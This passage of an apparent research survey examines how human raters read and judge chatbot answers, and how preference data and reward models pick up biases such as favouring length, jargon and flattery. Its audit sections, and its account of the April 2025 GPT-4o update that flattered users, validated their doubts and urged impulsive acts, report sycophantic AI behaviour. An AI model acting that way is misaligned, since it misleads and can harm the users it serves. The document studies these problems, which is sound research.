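No single test is enough. A rater who checks the facts only sometimes might pick the accurate answer 30 percent of the time. If each choice is independent, that rater will repeat an earlier choice 58 percent of the time (0.3² + 0.7²). Someone with no preference who leans towards polished answers could produce the same figures. Pointing out the error would distinguish them, because the first rater should choose the accurate answer from then on, while the second might go back to choosing the polished one.

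These tests would also identify people who notice an error and don't mind it, because those people would make the same choice before and after someone pointed out the error, and again weeks later.

Indecision can't explain all of the existing results. Whether a text contains a false statement, a program works or a number comes from the right column is a matter of fact, so raters who got these wrong in the experiments by Hosking, Wen and Beck and their colleagues had missed or misunderstood something. Indecision is a more plausible explanation for the scores given to greetings, for harm ratings that change with the wording, and for part of the overall quality scores.

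The closest thing to a direct test is a comparison in Hosking and colleagues' work. Some raters checked a text for the listed errors before giving it an overall score, while others gave a score without ever seeing the list. For almost every kind of error, the link between errors and overall scores was stronger among the raters who had checked. We would expect this if the list made raters aware of problems they would otherwise have overlooked. But undecided raters may also have used the list to decide what to care about, and because the same person checked for errors and gave the overall score, one bad impression could have affected both.

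In a better test, one group would check for factual errors and another for something trivial, then both would judge the same texts again weeks later without a list. None of the experiments described here did this.

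## Records of how raters read and decide

A preference label shows which answer a rater chose, but not whether they read either answer to the end. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) recorded how raters read as well as what they chose. In the study, 300 people recruited online each chose the more helpful response in ten pairs of chatbot responses from a public dataset. Three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs. The screen blurred all the text except the words under the participant's cursor, so the dataset, PreferRead, contains the time each person spent on each word.

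In 54 percent of trials, the rater left one part of the screen and later came back to it. Raters returned to the response they ended up choosing in 38.4 percent of cases, to the prompt in 26.1 percent and to the rejected response in 25.4 percent. Of those who re-read anything, 74 percent returned to the chosen response last. De Langis and colleagues suggest this was a final check before submitting. But people may also prefer whatever they read last, and the mouse records don't distinguish the two explanations.

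Raters often stopped reading before the end of a response. On average, they skipped 21.7 words of the rejected response (about 17 percent of the average length) and 15.6 words of the chosen one (about 11 percent), mostly near the end. In a separate measure, raters rested the cursor for at least 160 milliseconds on 55 percent of the words in the responses and 59 percent of those in the prompt, though readers don't need to pause on words like "the".

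### When stopping early makes sense

De Langis and colleagues think that raters often recognise the worse response early, which would explain why they skip more of it. If a response begins by answering the wrong question, for instance, its last paragraph is unlikely to make it the better one.

Suppose a rater has read half of each response, clearly prefers one, and thinks there is only a 2 percent chance that the endings would change their mind, so they stop reading. That chance can rise as the chatbot changes, but a rater who never reads the endings won't find out. They could miss an error at the end of the preferred response or a strength at the end of the other, such as a safety warning in the last line.

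The researchers tested whether reading habits were related to label quality by comparing pairs of raters who agreed and pairs who disagreed.

| | Raters who agreed | Raters who disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of words covered | 58% | 57% |
| Moves between the prompt and the responses | 2.42 | 2.56 |
| Reading time per word | 315 ms | 338 ms |

Re-reading was more common among raters who agreed, while switching back and forth between the two responses was more common among those who disagreed. Raters who return to a response once may be checking their judgment, while repeated switching may be a sign of indecision. The share of words raters read made no significant difference to agreement, and de Langis and colleagues conclude that skimming doesn't necessarily harm annotation quality.

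Agreement is a poor test of this, however. Two raters who both skip a false claim in the last paragraph will probably agree, and both may be wrong. Agreement was also low overall, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). With two equally common options, that means two raters agreed on about five in eight response pairs. A better test would use responses with known errors in different places, but PreferRead has none.

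A rater can also read part of a response closely without holding it against the response. In one example, a user asks what flavourings to mix into beef patties. One response suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The other says that the most interesting thing about mayonnaise is its use as a weapon. One rater spent a long time on that phrase and still chose that response.

The blurred screen changes how people read. In a pilot study, seven participants complained that it slowed them down, while others found it fun or said that seeing only a few words at a time helped them focus. Raters using an ordinary screen might therefore skip more or fewer words than these raters did. Earlier studies found that reading with the mouse resembles normal reading, but they used texts of only one or two sentences.

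### What gaze and mouse movements predict

An eye tracker can record reading without blurring the text. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) used one in a laboratory with 24 people. Each person judged 30 pairs of responses and could decline topics they didn't know enough about. Participants skipped many words, as in PreferRead. Their eyes never settled on about half the words.

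People spent slightly longer per word on rejected responses than on preferred ones. If the differences follow a bell curve, the rejected response had the longer time per word in about 58 percent of pairs. The "rejected" labels came from other people's choices in the original dataset, so the study doesn't test whether someone's eye movements predict their own choice.

Some of the difference may come from the wording of the responses, since awkward sentences take longer to read whether or not the reader is weighing them carefully. A computer model that estimates reading times from text alone also gave longer times for the rejected responses, although the gap was smaller.

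*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) tried to predict people's own choices. Online workers asked chatbots about topics they weren't very familiar with, while a website recorded their mouse movements and used their webcams to estimate where they were looking. In 695 side-by-side comparisons, models given only the text predicted the worker's preference about 55 percent of the time, barely better than chance. A model that used mouse and gaze data was right 64 percent of the time.

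The 64 percent figure is probably too high. The researchers picked the 50 most useful measurements by looking at all the data, including the comparisons they later used for testing. Without this selection, accuracy was 61 percent.

People tended to prefer the response they spent longer on and read further into, which fits the skipping in PreferRead. The laboratory study found that people spent more time per word on rejected responses, but the two findings are compatible because someone can read a bad response slowly and still stop halfway.

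The mouse data were more useful than the gaze data, partly because workers had to move the cursor into a long response's text box to scroll through it. The cursor's position therefore partly showed which response they were reading. For short responses, it was only weakly related to where they were looking.

Chang and colleagues also found that people looked mostly at the early part of a response, and that page layout affected where they looked. They concentrated on the opening words of the response on the right, but on the end of the first line and the start of the next few lines of the response on the left. Some people barely read the responses at all. The true share of such people may be higher than the data suggest, because the researchers removed 24 of the original 83 workers after checking how much text they had viewed and how well they could summarise the conversation.

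These signals could help developers guess which response a user prefers without asking. They don't show whether the preference is well founded, since a persuasive response with a false conclusion might also keep someone reading to the end.

More accurate predictions of preference also didn't always produce better models. Chang and colleagues used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models, then had another AI model score the results out of 10. Predictions from text alone raised the average score by 0.12 points, and predictions that also used mouse data raised it by 0.35. Adding gaze data made the predictions more accurate but reduced the improvement to 0.19.

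### How people explain their choices

Reading records show what people looked at, but not how they used it to decide. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should receive a donated kidney. Each participant compared three pairs of patients, who were described by the years of life they would gain, number of dependents, obesity level, expected working hours, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes.

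Participants simplified these descriptions in several ways.

- **Turning numbers into thresholds.** Three people cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Others counted waiting time only once it reached about five years. The researchers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average, so this threshold came partly from the briefing.
- **Ignoring small differences.** One participant disregarded a two-year difference in waiting time and decided by years of life gained.
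- **Tallying.** Four people gave the patients points when the choice was difficult. One gave a patient three points for having more dependents, more years to gain and a normal weight, and gave the other patient two.
- **Relying on one feature.** Eight people justified a choice by a single feature. In the same difficult comparison, one of them went by years of life gained and another by waiting time, and they chose different patients.

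After full consideration, people might endorse some of these simplifications but not others, and both kinds can produce identical choices. The participant who disregarded the small difference in waiting time also considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, explaining that "the suffering is enormous in both situations", whether one child or two might lose a parent. This is a considered moral view, and a learned reward should reflect it. A participant who settled on years of life gained described being "in a spot of indecisiveness". That person may have relied on one feature just to get past a hard choice, and might not want a hospital to apply the same rule to everyone.

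Four of the 20 participants changed their minds during the interview. One had said that working hours shouldn't matter, but then began to use them as a sign of a patient's quality of life. A learner might infer a different reward from this person's early choices than from the later ones. Six participants expressed uncertainty about their judgments.

These findings come from a small group, and the researchers chose two of the three comparisons because people in an earlier study often changed their answers to them. People may use shortcuts less when a choice is easy. The explanations may also be unreliable, as they were in the choice-blindness experiment. When Keswani and colleagues asked participants to describe their decision rule, most said they weighed the features against each other but couldn't give exact weights. Many also confused the rule they had used with the policy they would recommend.

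### Fitting simplified rules to choices

Some of the same researchers then built a model that can learn such rules from people's choices. In Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, a person first "edits" each feature, for example by turning a number into a yes or no, and then combines the results. The probability of choosing patient A over patient B is

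$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\sigma\left(\sum_i h_i(a_i)-\sum_i h_i(b_i)\right)$$

Here a_i and b_i are the two patients' values on feature i, and the editing rule h_i turns each value into points. The function σ turns the difference in points into a probability. With the usual choice of σ, this is the Bradley-Terry model whose reward is the sum of the edited features.

In an ordinary weighted sum, h_i multiplies the value by a weight, so a third dependent counts as much as the first. The two-stage model can learn that the first dependent matters a great deal and the others not at all. It can also let one feature change how the others count, so years of life gained might matter only for patients without dependents.

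To test the model, the researchers programmed five simulated decision-makers with rules based on the interviews. One gives a point to the patient who would gain more years of life, a point to each patient with any dependents, and a point to each patient who has waited more than six years. The table shows these rules applied to two invented patients.

| Feature | Patient A | Patient B | A's points | B's points |
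|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 12 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Dependents | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Years waiting | 7 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | | 3 | 1 |

Patient A leads by two points. The simulated decision-maker adds a random error to this difference, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so it chooses A about 98 percent of the time. If A had no dependents, the lead would shrink to one point and it would choose A 84 percent of the time. Giving B three more dependents would not change the lead or this percentage. A weighted sum can't reproduce this pattern, because any weight that raises A's score for the first dependent also raises B's score for the second and third.

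The researchers also used choices from 55 real people who had each compared several hundred pairs of patients. They fitted a separate model to each person, using 70 percent of the choices, and tested it on the rest.

| Model | 15 people in the first study | 40 people in the second study | Simulated decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Weighted sum (logistic regression) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
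| Bradley-Terry with a neural network | 90% | 78% | 77% |
| Standard neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

For real people, the two-stage model was at most one percentage point better than a weighted sum. It had a clearer advantage with the simulated decision-makers, which the researchers had programmed to use the kinds of rules the model was designed to learn. The comparisons given to real people were also a weak test for thresholds. For example, patients in the first study had zero, one or two dependents, and a straight line can fit three values fairly well even if the person deciding uses a threshold.

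The fitted rules can still suggest how someone decides. For one participant, a patient's first dependent mattered much more than the second. The two-stage model predicted 78 percent of this participant's choices and a weighted sum predicted 76 percent, a gap smaller than the usual variation between test runs. The participant may have considered only whether a patient had any dependents, but someone who counted every dependent and cared much less about each additional one could make the same choices.

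A weighted sum and a threshold rule may predict the original choices almost equally well but can give different results for cases outside that data. If a hospital compares a patient with one dependent to a patient with six, the weighted sum will strongly favour the second, while the threshold rule will treat them as equal on this feature.

The model can also only approximate some of the habits from the interviews, because it totals each patient's points before comparing patients. Suppose someone always ignores a two-year difference in waiting time but cares about a six-year difference. To match the first habit, the model must give the same points for waiting zero, two, four and six years, so it would ignore the six-year difference too. The simulated decision-maker in the example causes a similar problem, because it gives one point for a larger gain in years of life, however large the difference.

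### Time, pay and strain

How people are paid affects whether careful reading is worth their time. PreferRead participants received $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons. At the speeds the researchers recorded, reading two responses of average length would take nearly a minute and a half, so ten pairs would take about 15 minutes, not counting the prompts and the tutorial. The pay works out to $9 an hour for someone who finished everything in 20 minutes and $6 an hour for someone who took 30. Keswani and colleagues paid at least $20 per interview, and more if it ran beyond 45 minutes, so participants didn't lose money by thinking for longer.

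The time people spend on a task ranges from under 90 seconds per pair of texts in Hosking and colleagues' experiment to hours for a rubric writer like Katya. It is harder to find out how long commercial raters spend on a comparison. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that the available datasets usually don't include workload, breaks or time on task.

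A review of earlier research and journalism describes data workers with low pay, insecure contracts, large workloads and little psychological support. Some felt pressure to keep working while distressed. Most of this evidence comes from content moderation and safety labelling, where people see violent or abusive material. Workers who compare chatbot answers may face similar conditions, especially if the same companies employ them for both jobs, but there is much less direct evidence about them.

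Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that such conditions could change what raters prefer. They use "rater state" to cover a person's emotions, attention and self-control while working. Their main hypothesis is that people under prolonged strain will favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. This differs from skipping text because a strained rater could read every word and still choose differently than they would on a better day.

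They illustrate the possible effect with invented numbers. Suppose strained raters produce a fifth of the labels and are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. If other raters are evenly split, the comforting answer's overall share rises from 50 to 53 percent, and its fitted reward rises by about 0.12 compared with the alternative. Training can magnify this small advantage. In their model, the odds of producing the comforting answer are multiplied by

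$$e^{0.12/\lambda}$$

where λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original chatbot. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

Hiring more raters under the same conditions wouldn't remove the shift, and shared conditions would also make the shift harder to measure. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation between judgments within a group is 0.1, their labels are about as informative as those of 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured this correlation for people who compare chatbot answers.

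Rater state bias is still a hypothesis, and an audit is planned but has no results yet. The audit would give chatbots 200 prompts, some about grief, abuse or loneliness and others about neutral subjects, and measure how quickly and strongly the answers validate the user's feelings. A pilot would compare three versions of one open model from successive stages of its training.

The pilot is meant to test the measurements, not to find the cause of any pattern they reveal. GPT-4o, not human raters, gave the preference ratings for the new comparisons used to train the second version. So even if that version were much more comforting than the first, this wouldn't show that strained workers caused the difference.

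A direct test would follow the same raters over time and check whether their choices change with their workload or the material they have seen. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that this requires records held by the companies. PreferRead's participants judged only ten pairs, so the study cannot show what happens over a full shift or after months of the work. The earlier keystroke study of question writers cannot show this either.

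## Audits of preference data, reward models and deployed systems

Few datasets record how raters read the answers they compare, but several public ones contain the answers and the raters' choices. Researchers can search these for surface features that are more common in the chosen answers, then test whether a reward model has learned to reward them.

Suppose a preference dataset has 1,000 pairs in which only one answer contains a bulleted list, and raters chose that answer 650 times. They may like lists, but the answers with lists may also have been more accurate. To find out whether a reward model rewards the list itself, an auditor can write the same answer with and without a list and compare the two scores. The auditor also needs to ask people to choose between the two versions. Without their choices, the auditor can't tell whether the reward model is biased or has correctly learned what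 people like.

### Length and format in people's choices

Length was one of the first of these features to attract attention. In *A Long Way to Go* (2024), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues found that longer answers tend to win in preference datasets, and that rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement from RLHF in their experiments.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found a similar pattern in the PRISM scores of 1,396 people. Among answers to the same prompt, each additional standard deviation of length went with 5.6 more points on the 100-point scale, after controlling for which chatbot wrote the answer, the answer's position on the screen and eleven other text features. Lists and headings went with 1.9 more points, and refusals or disclaimers with 2.1 fewer.

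Longer answers may simply have been better. Half of the answers had 57 words or fewer, and many of these probably left out something useful. People also judged longer answers to be more factual and informative, and they may have been right. But the study didn't include a fact-check, so some people may have taken length as a sign of accuracy without checking the facts.

An auditor who measures only length and lists will miss preferences they didn't think to check. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) therefore derived the features from the data. They converted each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, then subtracted one answer's numbers from the other's in each pair. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes data using only a few features at a time, summarised each difference with about four of 32 possible features. A language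 model then looked at examples of each feature and described it in words, such as "uses emojis". Finally, the researchers estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred when length stayed the same.

They applied this method to seven datasets. The table shows some of the results, including two from hh-rlhf, a dataset Anthropic collected to make chatbots helpful and harmless.

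| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| hh-rlhf | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| hh-rlhf | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

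Some of these preferences don't come from overlooking a feature. On Chatbot Arena, the losing answer had often correctly refused a toxic request while the winning answer produced unsafe content. Voters can hardly have missed the refusal, and they seem to have wanted an answer that a developer might not want to reward.

The result for sustainability is more surprising, because 75 percent of Community Alignment's raters describe themselves as politically centre or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability wasn't relevant to the prompts. The raters had good reason to reject answers that brought it up, but a reward model could learn to penalise sustainability even when someone asks about it.

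Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and coding, because the numerical summaries of text that their method uses are unlikely to represent correctness. The method can therefore detect a preference for headings, but not whether raters missed factual errors.

A dataset also reveals preferences only for features that differ between the answers being compared. According to *Feedback Forensics* (2025), structured formatting is much less common in PRISM than in data from public chatbot arenas, so PRISM provides less evidence of whether people like it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) audits how often answers agree with users in 41,787 examples from Chatbot Arena, Community Alignment and hh-rlhf. It notes that the three datasets differ in the claims users make and in how open users seem to be to other views. Agreement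 could therefore win more often in one dataset without its raters being more susceptible to flattery.

Features of answers also tend to occur together. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French government-backed chatbot arena, found that votes were associated with formatting, length and language, but that many of these associations overlap. When long answers usually have headings, votes alone give little basis for estimating how much each feature influenced voters.

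### Pairs that differ in one feature

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate such features by rewriting answers. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, excessive agreement with the user, and vagueness, which they defined as making many general claims instead of a few specific ones.

For each feature, the researchers had GPT-4o answer 100 questions, rewrite each answer to strengthen the feature, and then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites and left out the original answer, because rewriting can change a text in unintended ways and they wanted both versions to have been rewritten.

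Four reward models trained on the same public data evaluated the pairs, as did three commercial language models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Three people also judged each pair. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 percent of pairs, averaged over the five features.

The disagreement varied widely between features. The reward models preferred the longer version 60 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for people. For jargon, the figures were 48 and 21 percent. The reward models and people disagreed little about lists, because both nearly always chose the structured version. The reward models chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did, but the commercial judges chose it about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people.

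The human verdicts are an unreliable standard for some features. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured agreement by giving a pair 1 point if all three people agreed and two-thirds of a point if only two did. Three people choosing by coin toss would average 75 percent, or slightly less if they sometimes declared a tie. The real raters scored 72 percent for length and 74 percent for flattery. They preferred shorter answers overall but hardly agreed about which pairs were exceptions. A reward model could match this general preference and still often differ from the majority on individual pairs.

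People agreed much more about vagueness (86 percent), but here the three judges had co-written the paper and knew what they were testing. In the paper's printed example, they preferred a specific account of research on clarification questions, while the reward models scored a vague one higher. The rewriting had also changed the structure, so that the vague answer is a series of labelled points and the specific one is ordinary prose. Vagueness may therefore not have been the only reason for the higher score.

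### Tracing a preference back to the labels

To find out where the reward models' preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the training data. When only one answer used a list, the label favoured it 65.5 percent of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4 percent. The researchers treat these labels as human choices, but the collection combines several datasets, and AI models produced some of the labels.

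They report that the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices between rewritten answers, but −0.12 with people's choices. They conclude that reward models may amplify small imbalances in the data.

This comparison can exaggerate the effect because it is based only on which version scored higher, not by how much. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a win rate of 65.5 percent corresponds to a bonus of about 0.6 points for using a list. A reward model that learned exactly this bonus would prefer the list in 100 percent of pairs that differed only in format, even though it had not exaggerated the bonus. The reward models preferred lists in about 90 percent of rewritten pairs, so their bonus could still be smaller than the labels support.

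The result for jargon is more worrying. In the training data, answers with jargon won slightly more often, perhaps because they also contained more expert knowledge. When the researchers kept the content the same, people clearly disliked jargon, but the reward models chose it almost half the time. A developer looking only at the labels would not have noticed this mismatch.

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, traced the effect of labels differently, by comparing a reward model with an earlier version that hadn't yet learned from hh-rlhf. They had GPT-4 Turbo mark which of 19 features each answer had. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were what the dataset was supposed to teach. The other 17 included eloquence and a positive tone. The researchers then fitted the reward of each text t as

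$$r(t)=\alpha+\sum_i \beta_i x_i(t)+\text{error}$$

where xᵢ(t) is 1 if the text has feature i and 0 if not, and α is a baseline for the prompt. They call βᵢ the "feature imprint". It estimates how many points the feature adds when the other measured features stay the same.

Training on the human choices in hh-rlhf raised the reward model's imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81, so the model came to rely less on eloquence. People who notice style can evidently still provide labels that train a model to reward other qualities, especially when harmful answers are easy to recognise.

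After training, the reward model still disagreed with the human label on 26 percent of the dataset's 160,800 pairs, down from 43 percent before. On 8 percent of pairs, it had agreed with the label before training but no longer did. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on 86 percent of the pairs where the reward model agreed with it both before and after training, but on only 34 percent of those where the reward model disagreed both times.

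Revel and colleagues think noisy labels are partly responsible. Some raters may have clicked carelessly or missed something that both AI models detected. But two AI models can make the same mistake, and a person may have noticed a problem that neither detected. Someone would have to examine the disputed pairs carefully to decide between these explanations.

### Shortcuts that reward models find

A reward model can also pick up patterns that nobody meant to teach it. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for these in PRISM and Community Alignment. They trained the same small reward model on 25 different selections of each dataset, so that each pair was part of the training data 20 times and absent five times. Their measure of memorisation is

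$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{pair in training data})-P(\text{correct}\mid\text{pair left out})$$

where "correct" means agreeing with the human choice. Suppose a rater chose the shorter of two answers. If the reward model predicts this choice with a probability of 0.8 after training on the pair and 0.3 otherwise, the difference is 0.5. The model had to memorise the choice because its general rules pointed to the longer answer.

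Researchers found that, on new pairs, the reward models tended to favour longer and more complex answers and those that complied with the request. The models mostly had to memorise the cases where someone preferred a short answer or a refusal. Memorising these exceptions improves a model's results on its training data, but the model still rewards length and compliance when it scores new answers.

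In PRISM, how well the reward models predicted choices depended most on which of 21 chatbots had written the answers. The models seem to have learned to recognise the style of popular chatbots. In Community Alignment, the reward models did much worse on new pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Almost all of these people had joined in a second round of recruitment, and the researchers found no difference in their English proficiency or the topics they discussed. The researchers conclude that the reward models had memorised features of this group.

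These results are associations, and five trials without a pair give only a rough estimate of how well a model predicts that pair. The reward models had only about a billion parameters, although a smaller experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions. The results are useful here because a dataset's origins can affect the reward even when every rater has read carefully.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including one that led a popular leaderboard. For each school mathematics problem, they compared a wrong answer with short and long versions of a correct one. The wrong answers and the short correct ones averaged fewer than 200 words, and the long correct ones averaged 477. A reward model without a length bias should choose the correct answer equally often whether it is short or long.

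The oldest reward model did better when the correct answer was long. Several newer ones did worse in that case, sometimes preferring a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had chosen the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this created a bias towards short ones. We therefore can't tell what raters paid attention to just from whether a reward model favours long answers.

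The researchers also found biases that newer training methods had not removed:

- All five models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer introduced by "I'm not entirely sure".
- When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right, the model favoured agreeing with the user between 24 and 63 percent of the time.
- In multiple-choice questions, all five models favoured some positions in the list of options over others.

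Raters' tastes seem unlikely to explain why an answer would score higher as option A than as option C. The first two biases could come from raters, but the experiment doesn't link them to any labels.

### Votes that no single score can explain

Xing ran a different kind of audit, which doesn't require choosing features. It checks whether the log odds of one chatbot being preferred to another sum to zero around loops of comparisons, such as A against B, B against C and C against A. They must if each chatbot has a single score, but they need not if raters' attention is uneven.

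The test used a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena comparisons between 64 chatbots. Xing removed ties, which made up 31 percent of the comparisons, and kept only pairs of chatbots with at least 100 remaining votes. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs involving 32 chatbots.

The best set of scores left 4.2 percent of the variation in the log odds unexplained. Because the number of votes is limited, some variation would be unexplained even if each chatbot had a single true score. In 2,000 simulations that assumed single scores, the unexplained share averaged 2.5 percent and rarely reached 4.2 percent (p = 0.008). The votes are therefore somewhat more inconsistent than chance would produce, but a single score per chatbot still explains most of the variation.

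The excess was largest for coding prompts, where checking an answer may take the most attention, and absent for mathematics prompts, but the votes were too few to be confident about these differences. The evidence for the main result weakened to p = 0.06 when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side.

Xing warns that combining votes across prompts and people can itself create cycles. Suppose half of the votes concern coding, where chatbots A, B and C have scores of 3, 1 and 0, and half concern poetry, where their scores are 0, 1 and 0. All voters are fully attentive and follow the Bradley-Terry model. In the combined votes, the log odds are 0.30 for A over B and 1.00 for B over C. These should add up to 1.30 for A over C, but the actual figure is 0.98. A test that ignored the prompt's subject would find an inconsistency even though no voter had overlooked anything.

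The result is therefore evidence against a single score for these combined votes. Limited attention could explain it, but the result doesn't show that attention is the cause. A better test would collect many votes on the same few answers from people with known tastes, so that the prompts and voters stayed the same across comparisons.

### Taste, inattention or a shortcut

Formatted answers may win in an audit because people like the format, because they use it as a substitute for checking the content, or because the reward model has exaggerated its importance. The evidence suggests that the explanation differs from feature to feature.

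The preference for lists seems to be at least partly a matter of taste. People in the rewriting experiment chose lists even though the content was supposed to be the same, and a list can make an answer easier to use. Movva and colleagues also found that the choice between paragraphs and lists divided Community Alignment's raters more than any other feature they identified. They estimate that 18 percent of raters prefer paragraphs, although raters as a whole strongly favor lists. Taste would explain stable differences like these, but they could also arise if some people habitually skim and others don't.

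People's own comments offer better evidence about length. Chen and colleagues searched the written feedback in PRISM for requests for shorter or longer answers. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight when they scored new ones. The researchers estimate that someone who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations would give length roughly no weight. Few people asked anywhere near that often, and the search found only about a fifth of the requests about length. Still, if preferences about length came only from inattention, the link between what people asked for and what they rewarded would be hard to explain.

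The priorities people stated before using the chatbots were less informative. Those who prioritized factual accuracy did not give noticeably more weight to names and numbers, the researchers' rough measure of factual content. People may not reward what they say they value, or counting names and numbers may be a bad way to measure accuracy, since the count had almost no connection with how factual people thought an answer was. When the researchers instead used other participants' opinions of each chatbot, people did give higher scores to chatbots that were strong on the qualities they had said they valued.

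Inattention is a more plausible explanation for the penalty on hedging. Raters of hh-rlhf tended to reject answers that expressed uncertainty, and in the experiments by Hosking and colleagues, people reported fewer errors in confident texts although those texts contained more. A person who knows that an answer is wrong has little reason to want it stated with more confidence. But a rater may also reject a hedged answer because it is evasive or unhelpful, so even here the labels alone can't show which explanation is right. An auditor could give some raters a fact-checked key and ask them to judge the same answers. If their dislike of hedging disappeared only for wrong answers, the original raters probably hadn't known which answers were wrong.

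### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case from a deployed system involves ordinary users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become too sycophantic. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that, as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

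OpenAI added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI's usual pre-release checks did not stop the update. Automated evaluations looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update.

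This case shows that a company can train on real users' approval, see good results on its main measures and still release a model that it soon considers worse. It is unclear how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and it did not publish a comparison with a version trained without the ratings.

We also don't know whether users overlooked anything. Someone who gives a flattering reply a thumbs-up may have recognised the flattery and enjoyed it, or may have believed that the praise was deserved. Users also couldn't have foreseen some consequences when they clicked, however carefully they read, such as how an impulsive decision would turn out. Thumbs ratings also differ from the comparisons that paid raters make, because users see one answer, choose whether to rate it and have no instructions about what to reward.

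### What outsiders can examine

Leading AI companies publish very little of their preference data, so outsiders can't repeat these audits on the systems most people use. OpenAI has not released the ratings behind the GPT-4o update. Anthropic published hh-rlhf in 2022, and researchers were still relying on it in 2026. PRISM's scores date from late 2023, when chatbots wrote much shorter and weaker answers than they do now.

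The reward models in these studies are public, and most are small. The largest that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested has 27 billion parameters, and the one in the hh-rlhf study has 435 million. Companies may have removed some of these biases from their own reward models or introduced others. Their raters may differ too, since an arena visitor who votes for fun lacks the instructions and expertise of a professional paid to judge legal or medical answers.

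As Xing points out, annotation platforms typically record how long people take to decide, and companies could release those times without publishing any conversations. In an older experiment, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The response times contained information about the size of the difference, but the choices contained almost none.

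Response times would be harder to interpret for long texts. A rater who struggles to choose between two equally good answers will be slow, but one who misses a hidden error may decide as quickly as if the better answer were obvious. To distinguish a rater who missed an error from one who had an easy choice, a researcher would also need to know which answers contained errors.

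## Tests of remedies

If raters pick wrong answers because they don't check the facts, getting them to check should change their choices and the reward fitted to those choices. Changing what raters consider therefore also tests whether an oversight caused the problem. Correcting existing labels or a trained reward model reveals less about the raters, because such corrections can work regardless of what caused the error.

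Labels alone can't separate an answer's value from the effects of raters' attention and defaults, so every remedy needs information beyond the labels or an assumption in its place.

### Asking about particular features

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked people about features as well as overall choices. In their main task, a mushroom's tastiness was a weighted sum of up to six features, such as colour, smell and weight. Twelve participants only chose the better of two mushrooms. Another twelve also said which mushroom they preferred on each feature. A third group of twelve did both and also described in words which features mattered.

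The learner treats any feature a person doesn't mention as irrelevant to that choice. If someone prefers one mushroom over another for its colour and says nothing about weight, the learner adds a copy of the pair with the two weights swapped and keeps the same label.

The learner needed fewer comparisons to reach an accurate reward with both feature answers and descriptions than with choices alone. The advantage was largest when few features mattered. People who answered feature questions without giving descriptions took longer and found the task harder than those who only made choices. Those who also gave descriptions neither took longer nor found it harder, which is odd because they had more to do. With groups of only twelve, these results are not conclusive.

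The researchers gave participants the reward function and trained them to calculate each mushroom's score, so this experiment doesn't test for oversights. It shows that feature answers are informative when people already know what matters.

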